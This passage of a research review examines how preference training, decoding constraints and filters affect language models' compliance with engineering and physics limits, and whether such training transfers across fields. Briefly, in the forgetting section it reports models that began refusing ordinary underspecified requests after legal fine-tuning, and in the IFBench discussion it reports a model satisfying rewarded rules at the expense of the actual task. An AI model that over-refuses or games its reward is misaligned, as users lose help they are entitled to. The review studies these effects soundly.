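Give every stored answer a cost, which is zero if it complies fully and grows with the severity of its violations. A DPO step on a conflict pair moves probability toward the costlier answer, so it tends to raise the expected cost of what the model writes. Steps on the remaining pairs, called matching pairs, tend to lower it. Whether the cost rises overall depends on which effect is larger, and Liu and Yan estimate this before training with a ratio:

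$$\rho^* = \frac{\text{total cost reduction over matching pairs}}{\text{total cost increase over conflict pairs}} = \frac{(1-p_c)\,m}{p_c\,k}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of conflict pairs, $m$ is the average cost gap in matching pairs, and $k$ is the average cost gap in conflict pairs. A ratio below 1 predicts drift, while at 1 or above plain DPO should need no correction.

In an invented set of 1,000 pairs of welding answers, each answer has a cost from 0 to 1, and a lower cost means better compliance. In 600 matching pairs, the preferred answer's cost is lower by 0.2 on average, a total reduction of 120. In 400 conflict pairs, it is higher by 0.5 on average, a total increase of 200. The ratio of the reduction to the increase is 120/200 = 0.6, so plain DPO should drift toward less compliant answers even though most pairs favour the more compliant one. The two totals would be equal if the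 average gap in the conflict pairs were 0.3.

The ratio needs only the costs of the stored answers, which a checker can supply without any training. But it depends on three assumptions:

- The updates are small enough for a linear approximation.
- Every pair has the same influence. This is exactly true at the first step, when the model equals its reference, and less true later.
- Per unit of cost gap, learning a conflict pair changes the model's expected cost about as much as learning a matching pair.

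The last assumption, that every pair has equal influence, is the hardest to justify. A pair that teaches the model to state a travel speed could affect thousands of answers, while one about an unusual alloy might affect very few. The assumption also becomes less accurate as training proceeds. When Liu and Yan recalculated the ratio on one data set using the pairs' actual influence, it fell from 0.71 to 0.60, which means the conflict pairs were more harmful relative to the matching ones than the first estimate suggested.

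### How CoDPO restores the balance

Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO) changes plain DPO by giving conflict pairs less weight and shifting the point at which a pair counts as learned.

In the welding example, if every conflict pair had a gap of exactly 0.5, a weight of 0.6 on each would restore the balance, since 400 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 120. Real gaps vary, so CoDPO makes the weight depend on severity:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|\Delta s|}{\tau}\right)^{8}\right)$$

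where $\Delta s$ is the difference between the two answers' compliance scores. Meng and colleagues used the same form for video with an exponent of 1 and tuned $\tau$ by experiment. CoDPO instead searches for the $\tau$ at which the average weight of the conflict pairs equals $\rho^*$. The exponent of 8 turns the curve into something close to a cut-off. If $\tau$ is 0.6, a gap of 0.3 keeps 99.6% of its weight, a gap of 0.6 keeps 37%, and a gap of 0.9 keeps practically none. The model can still learn from a well-written answer with a small rounding error, while an answer that recommends the wrong kind of current has almost no influence.

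The shift adds $\lambda\,\Delta c$ to the DPO margin, $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$, where $\Delta c$ is the preferred answer's cost minus the rejected one's. A larger margin means a smaller update, so the shift reduces updates for conflict pairs and increases them for matching pairs.

CoDPO caps $\lambda$ at $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta c] / (\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta c^2])$, the value that should cancel the drift without any weights. If the welding pairs all have their group's average gap, the mean of $\Delta c$ is 0.08 and the mean of its square is 0.124. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the cap is 12.9. At that value, the factor that scales each update at the first step falls from 0.5 to 0.344 for conflict pairs and rises to 0.564 for matching pairs. The cost increase becomes 200 × 0.344 ≈ 69 and the reduction 120 × 0.564 ≈ 68, so they nearly cancel.

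Because the weights already remove part of the drift, CoDPO starts $\lambda$ at a tenth of this maximum. Every 500 steps it re-estimates the expected cost on the stored pairs and, if the cost has risen, raises $\lambda$ by another tenth.

Earlier in 2026, Viano, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed version of the shift in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They subtract a multiple of the difference between two answers' quality ratings, which gives the same loss if the rating is the negative of the cost. They prove that their method tolerates some noise in the ratings, which would be useful with an imperfect checker. However, the proof assumes that ratings estimate the quality annotators prefer, and in a conflict pair the constraint score ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the annotators.

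### Drift on six data sets

Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six sets of preference pairs. The last column gives the change in expected cost under plain DPO.

| Data set | Basis of the preference | Cost | Conflict pairs | $\rho^*$ | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness rating | Answer length | 57% | 0.71 | +20 characters |
| GSM8K | Detail of explanation | Wrong answer | 71% | 0.40 | +5.9 points |
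| ARC | Reward-model score | Wrong answer | 58% | 0.72 | +1.9 points |
| Math-Calc | Density of calculations | Wrong answer | 56% | 0.80 | +2.6 points |
| TL;DR | Human preference | Summary length | 58% | 0.59 | +1.0 characters |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Based on safety score | 2.5% | At least 1 | −0.003 |

The ratio correctly predicted whether each data set would drift. But it predicted no drift only for PKU-SafeRLHF, which was an easy case because it had so few conflict pairs. A data set with a ratio slightly above 1 would be a harder test. The high conflict rates also don't show how often people prefer wrong answers. The GSM8K pairs, for example, are model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, compared by how much they explain.

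The team varied the average weight of conflict pairs from 0 to 1 to see how it affected drift. On the five data sets with many conflicts, drift rose steadily with the weight. On HelpSteer2, it was −30 characters at a weight of 0.3, −5 at 0.7 and +20 at 1, and it crossed zero at about 0.76, close to the predicted 0.71. On the other four, drift crossed zero at a lower weight than predicted (0.50 instead of 0.80 on Math-Calc), so weights set by the ratio would leave some drift.

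Removing all conflict pairs stopped the drift, but the models also learned much less about preferences. On HelpSteer2, GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc, they achieved only 7 to 41% of plain DPO's gain in the probability of the preferred answer. On TL;DR, they did worse than before training.

Whether this is a real loss depends on why the preferred answers were chosen. In the heat-input example, the model should learn the preferred answer's clear organisation but not its impossible number. If a checker can compute the right number, a developer could put it in the preferred answer and train on the pair at full weight.

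All these measurements come from the stored answers in the training pairs. The team calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer in a pair and used these probabilities to compute the expected cost. The expected cost differs from a violation rate, because a model can favour 630 J/mm over 1,200 J/mm when given both and still write 900 J/mm in its own answer.

### What stricter methods give up

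The team compared CoDPO with five other methods. SafeDPO and PD-DPO constrain the expected cost, with PD-DPO adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. C2-DPO constrains the update itself. MODPO combines several objectives in one loss, and Rewarded Soups averages the weights of models trained for different objectives. For MODPO and Rewarded Soups, the table uses the setting with the least drift in either direction.

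| Method | HelpSteer2 drift (characters) | HelpSteer2 preferred answer | GSM8K drift (points) | GSM8K preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 45.4% | | 35.1% |
| Plain DPO | +59 | 56.6% | +12.9 | 45.3% |
| SafeDPO | −132 | 43.7% | −35.3 | 28.4% |
| PD-DPO | −128 | 45.2% | −36.0 | 28.9% |
| C2-DPO | About 0 | 45.7% | +0.4 | 35.3% |
| MODPO | −74 | 50.2% | −18.0 | 36.5% |
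| Rewarded Soups | +3 | 50.9% | +1.8 | 40.6% |
| CoDPO | +18.7 | 64.0% | +8.2 | 55.1% |

The columns headed "preferred answer" give the average probability that the model assigns to the preferred answer over the rejected one. CoDPO scores highest on this measure, including on ARC and Math-Calc. SafeDPO and PD-DPO score low almost entirely because of the data. In GSM8K, the preferred answer is the wrong one in 71% of pairs, so a model that always favoured the correct answer would agree with the preference in only 29%. SafeDPO scores 28.4% and PD-DPO 28.9%. The same calculation gives 43% for HelpSteer2, 42% for ARC and 44% for Math-Calc, and both methods score within about two points of each figure.

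For an engineer, SafeDPO's result on GSM8K would be better than CoDPO's. SafeDPO lowers the expected error rate on the stored pairs from about 36% to about 1%, but makes explanations less detailed. CoDPO raises the error rate by 8.2 points. CoDPO is better suited to constraints that a developer is willing to relax somewhat, such as length, than to a safety limit.

CoDPO also corrects much less of the drift when the cost is a wrong answer. It removes 68% of plain DPO's drift on HelpSteer2, but only 36% on GSM8K, 16% on ARC and 7% on Math-Calc. Most of the improvement comes from the weights, which also reduced drift on HelpSteer2 for three other base models and three other preference losses.

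The paper reports different drift for plain DPO in two experiments. On HelpSteer2, drift is +20 characters in the experiment that varied the weights and +59 in the comparison of methods, although the probability of the preferred answer is 56.6% in both. The figures for GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc also differ by a factor of two to three. The main text gives no reason. The experiments may have used different training runs or calculated cost differently, so it is safest to compare drift only within one table. For example, CoDPO's drift of +8.2 points on GSM8K is better than plain DPO's 12.9 in the same experiment but worse than its 5.9 in the other.

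CoDPO's higher probability of the preferred answer is also hard to explain. When the team varied the weights, giving conflict pairs less weight usually lowered that probability. Yet CoDPO gives them less weight in the comparison with plain DPO and scores 64.0%, well above it. The shift may be responsible, but the main text doesn't show this because it separates the effects of the weights and the shift only for drift, not for preference.

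Comparing newly written answers shows more directly how compliance affects preference performance. A judge model compared answers to all 7,220 HelpSteer2 prompts. CoDPO won 86.3% of comparisons with SafeDPO and lost none, so strictly enforcing the length constraint seems to have greatly reduced preference performance. Against plain DPO, CoDPO won 14.1% and lost 10.5%, with the rest tied. But it did about as well against C2-DPO, which had barely changed from the original model. The large gains on stored pairs therefore made little difference that this judge could detect in new answers.

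The video study by Meng and colleagues is closer to physics, but it reverses the roles, with physical plausibility as the preference and matching the prompt as the constraint. After SFT, plain DPO raised plausibility from 3.743 to 3.755 on a five-point scale but lowered prompt matching from 77.5 to 77.0 out of 100. Their full method reached 3.775 for plausibility and 78.3 for prompt matching.

These differences are small compared with the effect of $\tau$. As $\tau$ grows, the weights approach those of plain DPO, so the results should approach plain DPO's too. But in a version without staged training, prompt matching fell from 77.1 at a $\tau$ of 0.02 to 73.6 at 0.10, well below plain DPO's 77.0. If changing $\tau$ can move the score 3.5 points in an unexpected direction, a half-point drop is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

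### General ability after narrow training

Studies of domain constraints rarely measure how much compliance reduces preference performance. Kulkarni and colleagues claim "competitive performance in preference learning" for PKG-DPO but report no score to support it. They also give no violation rate for the model before preference training, so it is unclear whether plain DPO raised or lowered the rate to reach 23.4%. Their data could help because every pair includes the violations of both answers, which is what $\rho^*$ requires.

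The most relevant warning from engineering comes from *EngIntervene*, which reports that supervised fine-tuning on engineering answers improved three models' recognition of basic objects, functions and states. The same training made them worse at explaining relations, diagnosing constraints and reasoning about design changes. The models learned to imitate reference answers without learning to find the constraint that a design breaks.

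Researchers in other fields have measured general ability before and after narrow training, and the results range from almost no loss to near-total loss. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), training on German law lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6 to 71.0, while its scores on school science questions rose by two to three points. The product recommendation model in *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) fell from 94.31% to 92.65% on GSM8K when general text was mixed into its training, and to 4.70% without that text.

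The version without general text also scored 0.12% on MMLU, where random guessing among four options gives about 25%. The model must have stopped giving answers in a form the test could score, so this score doesn't measure how much knowledge it lost. *CRMA* (2026) documents a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B after training on five domains. In 1,319 mathematics answers, the model never used the marker the standard scoring program looks for, and a simpler program extracted intermediate numbers instead of final answers. The model's MMLU score fell by 6.46 points.

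Fine-tuning often weakens instruction following more than knowledge. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning lowered the scores of five out of six models by 5.5 to 31.4 points on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. About a third of the loss disappeared when a different model wrote the training answers, so part of it came from the style of those answers. This loss is worrying for engineering because a user who asks for a procedure below 2.0 kJ/mm relies on the model to follow a constraint in the prompt, and training on stored rules could weaken that ability.

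Some models also begin to refuse more requests. *CapTrack* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on legal text, compliance with underspecified requests fell by 17.5% in Llama models and 54.9% in Gemma models, which increasingly refused to answer. Understanding of supplied text hardly changed. Measuring only the violation rate would miss this drop in compliance.

The training method affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares dozens of models trained with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For the same gain on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost less performance on older tasks. Models forgot more the further their output probabilities moved from the original model's. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning on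 science questions, but those models learned the new task more slowly.

Much of the difference may depend on where the training answers come from. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which trained models to solve jigsaw puzzles, SFT on correct solutions sampled from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT on solutions from elsewhere. A developer who wants to teach welding rules might therefore cause less forgetting by training on the model's own answers that pass a checker than by training on a handbook.

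Some of the ability a model loses in fine-tuning can be recovered. *HyperRepair* (2026) presents a repair method that raised the MMLU score of a Llama-3.1-8B model specialised in US Supreme Court cases from 35.4 to 46.7 and left its legal score practically unchanged.

All these figures measure the effect of narrow training as a whole. Isolating the effect of a constraint would require training two models on the same welding data, one with the constraint and one without, then giving both the same general tests and comparing their answers blind.

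### Blocking tokens

Developers can avoid forgetting altogether by constraining the model's output instead of changing its weights. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the model samples each token.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested this with Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They used 194 Italian cards and two models, and counted a description as compliant if it did not contain the target word, a forbidden word or a relative of a forbidden word.

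| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Blocking tokens in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Backtracking after a forbidden word | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Gemma complied on 34.0% of cards without being told which words to avoid. Steering its internal activations away from the forbidden concepts raised this only to 55.7%. Blocking worked better than prompting for Gemma but worse for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning. Nearly all the remaining failures under blocking and backtracking were descriptions that gave away the target word, which the program had not blocked.

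Blocking did not make the descriptions less useful. Another copy of Gemma had the target among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of Gemma's descriptions with backtracking and 11.3% with prompting, or about 33 cards versus 22, though a few descriptions that leaked the target may have contributed. Activation steering scored 21.1%, but more than 40% of its descriptions broke the rules, and forbidden words are usually good clues.

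In welding advice, blocking the phrase "direct current" would fail in two ways. The model could still write "DCEN", and it could no longer write the correct warning "do not use direct current". Blocking works better when a program can list every acceptable continuation. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method that does this with a knowledge graph. The method lists all paths within two hops of the entities in a question, and the model can choose only tokens that continue one of those paths while it writes its reasoning path. The model then writes an answer without this restriction, and a second, general model weighs several paths to produce the final answer.

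Every reasoning path therefore exists in the graph, though a path made entirely of true facts can still be the wrong one for the question. Without the constraint, only 62.4% of the correct answers on one question set and 48.1% on a harder one had reasoning paths that existed in the graph. Yet on the harder set, the constraint hardly changed how often the system found a correct answer. Even with the better of two general models, it found none for about a quarter of those questions.

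### Rules that no single token breaks

A program can enforce a simple range while the model writes. If TIG current must not exceed 500 A and the model has written "51", the program can forbid another digit, so that 510 never appears. A relation between quantities is harder to enforce because the error may not exist until the model writes the last number.

Suppose a model's welding procedure begins with a heat input of 1,200 J/mm and then gives 150 A and 12 V. At an efficiency of 0.7, the only travel speed that satisfies the heat input formula is 1.05 mm/s. A decoder that enforced the formula would make the model write that speed even if the joint needs 2 mm/s, so the procedure would be consistent but wrong. It would be better to go back and change the heat input, which requires a program that can revise earlier text.

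Other rules can be checked only on a finished design. A building's natural period and a grid's power balance, for example, depend on numbers that the model may not have written yet. For these rules, a program has to simulate the complete design before accepting or rejecting it.

### What a filter should achieve

A filter runs the checker on each finished answer, discards failures and has the model try again. If plain DPO breaks a rule in 23.4% of answers and attempts fail independently, four attempts in a row would fail only 0.3% of the time. Real failures cluster on hard questions, so the true rate would be higher, but the system can decline to answer when every attempt fails. If the filter uses the evaluator's rules, the delivered answers should contain almost no measured violations, because they have already passed the same test.

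The corresponding baseline in the PKG-DPO study is far from this. It is described as filtering applied after the model has generated a response, yet it has a violation rate of 18.2% and a critical violation rate of 6.3%, and it removed only 22% of plain DPO's violations. The filter may have used fewer rules than the evaluation or flagged bad answers without replacing them, or human experts may have counted violations that the rules don't cover. The paper doesn't specify. PKG-DPO's lower rate therefore doesn't show that training works better than a good filter.

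A measured violation rate of zero would not mean that the answers are sound. Suppose 23.4% of answers contain a violation, and the checker catches 90% of these while wrongly rejecting 2% of sound answers. About 3% of the answers that pass would still contain a violation, and the same checker would detect none of them. A fair test of a filter needs to use a separate checker or human experts, and to report the share of questions that the system declined to answer.

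Training takes time mostly at the start and can reduce the time that filtering adds to every use. With a filter that applied the evaluation's rules, a model trained with plain DPO would have to redo nearly one answer in four, compared with about one in 16 for PKG-DPO. When each check is a long simulation, having fewer answers to redo could justify the training, even if the filter alone would deliver equally compliant answers.

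## Do constraints learned in one domain carry over to another?

A filter works only where somebody has written a checker. Training could in principle help where no checker exists, because a model that learned to respect limits in welding might also respect them in pump design, even if its training included no rules about pumps. None of the studies of domain constraints described so far tested this. The closest evidence comes from physics problems and formatting rules. Training on simulated mechanics improved answers to real exam questions, and training on some formatting rules helped models follow new ones, though they still failed to follow about half of the new rules.

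### Five meanings of "generalises"

A claim that training generalises can mean at least five things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

| The training carries over to | Test for a model trained on TIG welding rules |
|---|---|
| New prompts | Fresh questions under the same rules |
| New parameter ranges | 25 mm plate, after training on plate of 3 to 10 mm |
| New rules in the same field | A minimum preheat temperature, after training on current and heat input |
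| A new field | The choice of a pump |
| A general habit of checking | An impossible number in any technical question, with no rule in the prompt |

Most results in the earlier sections, including PKG-DPO's violation rate and the scores for generated buildings, come from tests on new prompts. Li and colleagues tested a new range by using taller steel frames, and Cai and colleagues tested new rules within a field by using ten unseen equations. GRPO's gains on these tests were small or uneven. Kansal and Jha tested longer medical paths, but these joined facts from the same graph, so only their length was new.

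Some methods did move to a new field, but only as procedures that other people can rebuild with their own data. This differs from transfer, in which a trained model's weights help in a field it was not trained on. The chemistry thesis that reused Kansal and Jha's method needed a new graph and a newly trained model. The building study by Jiang and colleagues relies on Chinese design codes, so engineers elsewhere would need new examples and new reference values. The claim that PKG-DPO applies broadly is untested, and it also concerns the procedure rather than a trained model.

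Welding practice can't teach a model the pressure limit in a piping code, but it could teach a universal law such as conservation of energy, which also applies to pumps. Suppose a model recommends a pump that lifts 0.02 cubic metres of water per second through 30 metres and draws 5,000 watts. Lifting the water takes 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.02 × 30 ≈ 5,890 watts, so the pump would need an impossible efficiency of 1.18. This is the same mistake as the weld with 1,200 J/mm, which needs an efficiency of 1.33. A model could catch the pump error if it had learned from welding to compare the energy coming out with the energy going in, but not if it had only learned a typical efficiency for TIG.

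### From a simulator to Olympiad problems

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* gives the best evidence that practice in a simulator helps outside it. A program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and wedges, and runs them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It turns the recorded motion into questions, such as what a block's velocity is after three seconds. The scenes cover most of classical mechanics and some basic electromagnetism. Four Qwen2.5 models were each trained on about 6,400 of these questions, and Qwen3-30B, which writes longer answers, was trained for half as many steps. None of the training questions came from a textbook or an exam.

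| Model | Simulated questions | Textbook mechanics | Olympiad mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 31.9% → 39.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 44.5% → 46.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 49.3% → 51.7% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 50.6% → 53.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 53.9% → 59.0% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

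The abstract reports a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points on Olympiad problems, but the detailed results show 4.4 to 7.5, or about three to six more correct answers on the 77-problem test. A single model could gain that much by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation when all five models improve, on the textbook questions as well, but they all answered the same problems, so their results aren't fully independent.

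The 32B model also improved by 3 to 4 points on two other physics collections, and by 17.9 points (from 34.4% to 52.3%) on mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam. The paper attributes the large gain to how closely that exam matches the simulated scenes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model gained only 3.3 points on the textbook questions, which are also about mechanics.

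Most of the gain seems to have depended on removing questions with shortcuts, like the one in which a model can treat a block and a wedge as a single body. To find these questions, the program removes one part of the scene at a time, or replaces a joint with a rigid connection, and reruns the simulation. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question. This removed about 15% of the questions. Without the filter, the 3B model reached only 7.1% on the Olympiad problems instead of 13.2%.

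The form of the training questions also mattered. The 3B model scored 13.2% after training on numerical questions, 7.5% after training on questions that asked for a formula, and 5.8%, close to its starting score, after training on questions that asked for a missing quantity such as a mass. The simulator supplied the physics in all three cases, so a developer can't assume that any set of correct simulated answers will teach a model skills that carry over to other problems.

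These results measure accuracy, not constraint violations. A wrong answer to a mechanics problem may break conservation of energy or may just contain an arithmetic slip, and the score doesn't separate the two. The tests also cover only mechanics, so they show transfer from simulated questions to human-written ones in the same field. Some of the human-written questions involve situations that the simulator's parts don't cover. In one, a rocket leaves a planet that is near a star. The 32B model failed all eight attempts at this question before training and succeeded in four of eight afterwards, though this is one selected example.

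The method seems to carry over within mechanics. With minor corrections, a language-model agent added three exam problems that the program's scene language could not express. Other components of the system worked in a second simulator, Nvidia's Omniverse. Chemistry or welding would need a different simulator and a new set of parts.

### Between physics and mathematics

The same study contains a small test of transfer between fields. After the 32B model was trained on simulated mechanics, its score on MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 78.4% to 82.8%. On the 2025 AIME, a harder American contest, its score rose from 10.8% to 12.5%, which is four more correct answers out of 240 attempts.

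Training also carried over from mathematics to physics. The team trained the 3B model on DAPO-17K, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, and then tested it on the Olympiad physics problems.

| Training of the 3B model | Olympiad mechanics |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 10.0% |
| Mathematics and simulated physics | 10.4% |
| Simulated physics | 13.2% |

Training on mathematics alone produced more than half as much gain as training on simulated physics, and the difference may disappear for the larger models. Two models that other groups built from Qwen2.5-32B and trained on mathematics scored 24.7% and 25.5% on the Olympiad problems, while Qwen2.5-32B trained on simulated physics scored 25.2%. The paper compares the two mathematics models with its own best result, 40.0%, but that result came from Qwen3-30B, which scored 35.6% before any of this training.

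Much of what carries over may be skill at long calculations, which both subjects use. Qwen3-30B's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose during training, which fits this explanation. Better calculation would reduce some violations, such as a wrong heat input, but it would not help a model notice that a constraint applies.

### Gains that stay in the training environment

*OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a less encouraging result from *Can vision language models learn intuitive physics from interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). According to the report's summary, models that learn by interacting with an environment can improve there without acquiring physical knowledge that transfers to related settings. This is more worrying than a failure to transfer to a new field, because related settings can share the same physics.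 It doesn't contradict the Olympiad results, which come from text questions and a wide variety of scenes, but it means that a higher score in the training simulator is poor evidence of a skill that transfers.

The OmniFysics report describes a model with 4 billion parameters that takes images, video, sound and text. After SFT, a first stage of GRPO rewarded correct answers on general tasks. The model's score on PhyX, a test of physical reasoning, rose by 16.9 points, but its score on PhysBench, another physics test, fell, so the PhyX gain did not reflect a general improvement in physics. Its score on OmniBench, which tests joint understanding of sound and images, also fell, by about 12.7 points. A second stage added rewards for perceiving physical details correctly and raised PhysBench by 13.1 points and OmniBench by 21.1. The final model beat the SFT version on nine of ten tests.

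### From trained to unseen formatting rules

Research on formatting rules has tested transfer between constraints much more directly. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a benchmark of 58 constraints that a short program can check, such as keeping two statements for every question. They trained models on 29 other new constraints and on the 25 in IFEval, the older test on which medical fine-tuning lowered scores. After training, IFEval therefore tests the models on familiar constraints, and IFBench tests them on unfamiliar ones.

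The table covers Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the middle rows, DPO and GRPO used the same prompts and checking programs.

| Model | Trained rules (IFEval) | Unseen rules (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary SFT | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| SFT, then DPO on constraints | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO on constraints | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| After ordinary SFT and DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% |
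| Both, then DPO on constraints | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Both, then GRPO on constraints | 89.7% | 30.6% |
| Both, then the full GRPO recipe | 92.2% | 44.6% |

GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on the trained rules but by only 1 to 3 on the unseen rules in IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Comparing the two methods on trained rules would greatly overestimate how much better GRPO is on unseen ones.

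The full recipe did carry over to unseen rules, raising compliance by 19 points, with gains in every category the paper lists. Compliance with constraints on word use rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. But the model still failed 55% of the time on unseen rules, compared with 8% on trained ones. The best results on IFBench, about 54%, came from models that skipped ordinary fine-tuning and learned to reason before answering.

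The experiments also tested new parameter ranges. For example, a model trained on caps of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on caps of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range from the tested one consistently did worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well or better. For welding, this suggests that training data should cover all the plate thicknesses and heat inputs that users will ask about, because a model may not extend a rule beyond the values in its training data.

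Some types of constraint depended on direct practice more than others. IFEval scores fell the most when Pyatkin and colleagues removed all length constraints or all keyword constraints from training, but removing those on capital letters or layout made almost no difference. *VerIF* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After reinforcement learning on five types of constraint, most types in IFEval improved, including some outside the training set, but the trained types improved more.

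After this training, the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, a drawback that matters for engineering. In one example, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also requires certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never worked out the price.

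To discourage this, the team lowered the reward for compliant answers that a preference model rated poorly and raised it for those it rated well. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but compliance with unseen rules fell from 44.6% to 30%, 4.5 points above its starting level. The two runs differed in length and settings, so the change in reward may not explain the whole drop. Still, some of the transfer in the full recipe may have come from following the rule at the expense of the task. That would be a problem in engineering, where a welding procedure has to join the parts as well as meet every limit.

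### How far formatting rules resemble physical ones

Formatting rules and physical rules have some things in common. A program can check many of both, several may apply at once, and both can include a numerical limit, such as "at most 20 sentences" or "at most 2.0 kJ/mm".

The largest difference is that the formatting prompts state the rule. A user who asks how to weld aluminium doesn't add that TIG welding needs alternating current, so the model has to recall the rule and recognise that it applies. A model can also usually satisfy a formatting rule by rewording its answer, whereas lowering the heat input of a weld means changing the current, voltage or travel speed, and each change can break another constraint. IFBench doesn't test whether a model knows limits that the prompt leaves out, so for engineering it supports only the conclusion that training can improve how well a model follows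 new limits stated in the prompt.

Even among stated rules, training on those that are easy to check with code may not carry over well to the rest. *VerIF* trained a model using both code checks and a judge model. The model scored 72.0% on CFBench, a broad test of constraint following. It scored 73.0% when trained without the code checks and 59.0% when trained without the judge. On IFEval, however, both kinds of check helped.

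*SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow stated rules that are closer to science. The benchmark has 2,527 questions from chemistry, geography, biology, materials science and physics. Its prompts contain scientific constraints, such as a required unit, method or number of chemical bonds, and general ones, such as a required layout. GPT-5.2 met 88.7% of the scientific constraints and 74.7% of the general ones.

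Scientific rules may only appear easier here, because many of them name a step that a competent answer would include anyway, such as applying a particular law. GPT-5.2 met 95.9% of the constraints on method but only 68.6% of those on number, many of which require the model to read a scientific structure and count its parts. The average across models also varied by field, from 68.2% for constraints specific to chemistry to about 92% for physics. Any general tendency to follow constraints was too weak to even out these differences.

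Following instructions also did not ensure scientifically correct answers. In every model for which Shen and colleagues report these figures, fewer than 30% of answers were both correct and fully compliant. About 20% were correct but broke an instruction, so at least roughly two in five correct answers were non-compliant. For several models, over 30% of answers followed every instruction but were wrong. A violation rate based on SciMIF's instructions would count those wrong answers as successes.

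### Do frontier models still need special training?

General models have improved quickly, and it is unclear whether they still need special training. SciMIF can't settle the question because the models it tested have since been replaced and because it measures how well models follow stated instructions. More recent tests of physics itself give mixed results. GPT-6 Astra's final designs in *PhysDesignBench* were all eligible, but when GPT-6 Sol wrote MOOSE files without reasoning effort, most of the files that ran encoded the wrong physics.

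Two companies published demonstrations with real hardware in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. All three prototypes worked without fixes to their circuits. A little over a year earlier, the company's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Three successes are impressive but too few to estimate the failure rate well. A designer whose circuits failed 63% of the time would still produce three working circuits in a row about once in 20 tries.

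OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published six days earlier, describes a device that GPT-6 Astra designed for talking to the company's coding agent. Astra chose the components and designed the case, circuit board and software, with no direct edits by people. 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the design took under a week, with two employees supervising, and that a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch within a month.

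The device still needed several rounds of review and changes before it would be ready for production. According to 凤凰网, Astra did not always fully account for the manufacturer's production limits, tolerances or assembly details. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its nominal size. Suppose a lid is nominally 50.0 mm wide and its opening 50.2 mm. The lid fits at those sizes, but if each part can be off by 0.15 mm, the largest lid (50.15 mm) won't fit the smallest opening (50.05 mm). A model can do the arithmetic correctly and still get this wrong, because the 0.15 mm depends on the factory's machines. Such limits have to come from the prompt, a database or a checker, however capable the model is.

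The same news report gives scores on BenchCAD 2.0, which tests whether a model can reconstruct three-dimensional parts and identify the connections on a circuit board. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594 and a newer internal model scored 0.875. That is a large improvement in reading and reproducing designs, but the benchmark's description does not mention production limits.

Neither demonstration shows what a model can do without special training. Anthropic had worked with Diode Computers, a maker of circuit boards, to train Claude on tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs. OpenAI says it is also teaching its models to support engineering work. Neither company separates the progress due to this training from the progress due to general improvement.

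### The missing experiment

A direct test would train a model on the constraints of one field and test it on another. It would need at least four copies of the same model:

| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Quality only | Welding questions, with a reward for clear and useful answers |
| Formatting | The same, plus a reward for meeting formatting rules |
| Constraints | The same as "quality only", plus a reward for meeting welding rules |

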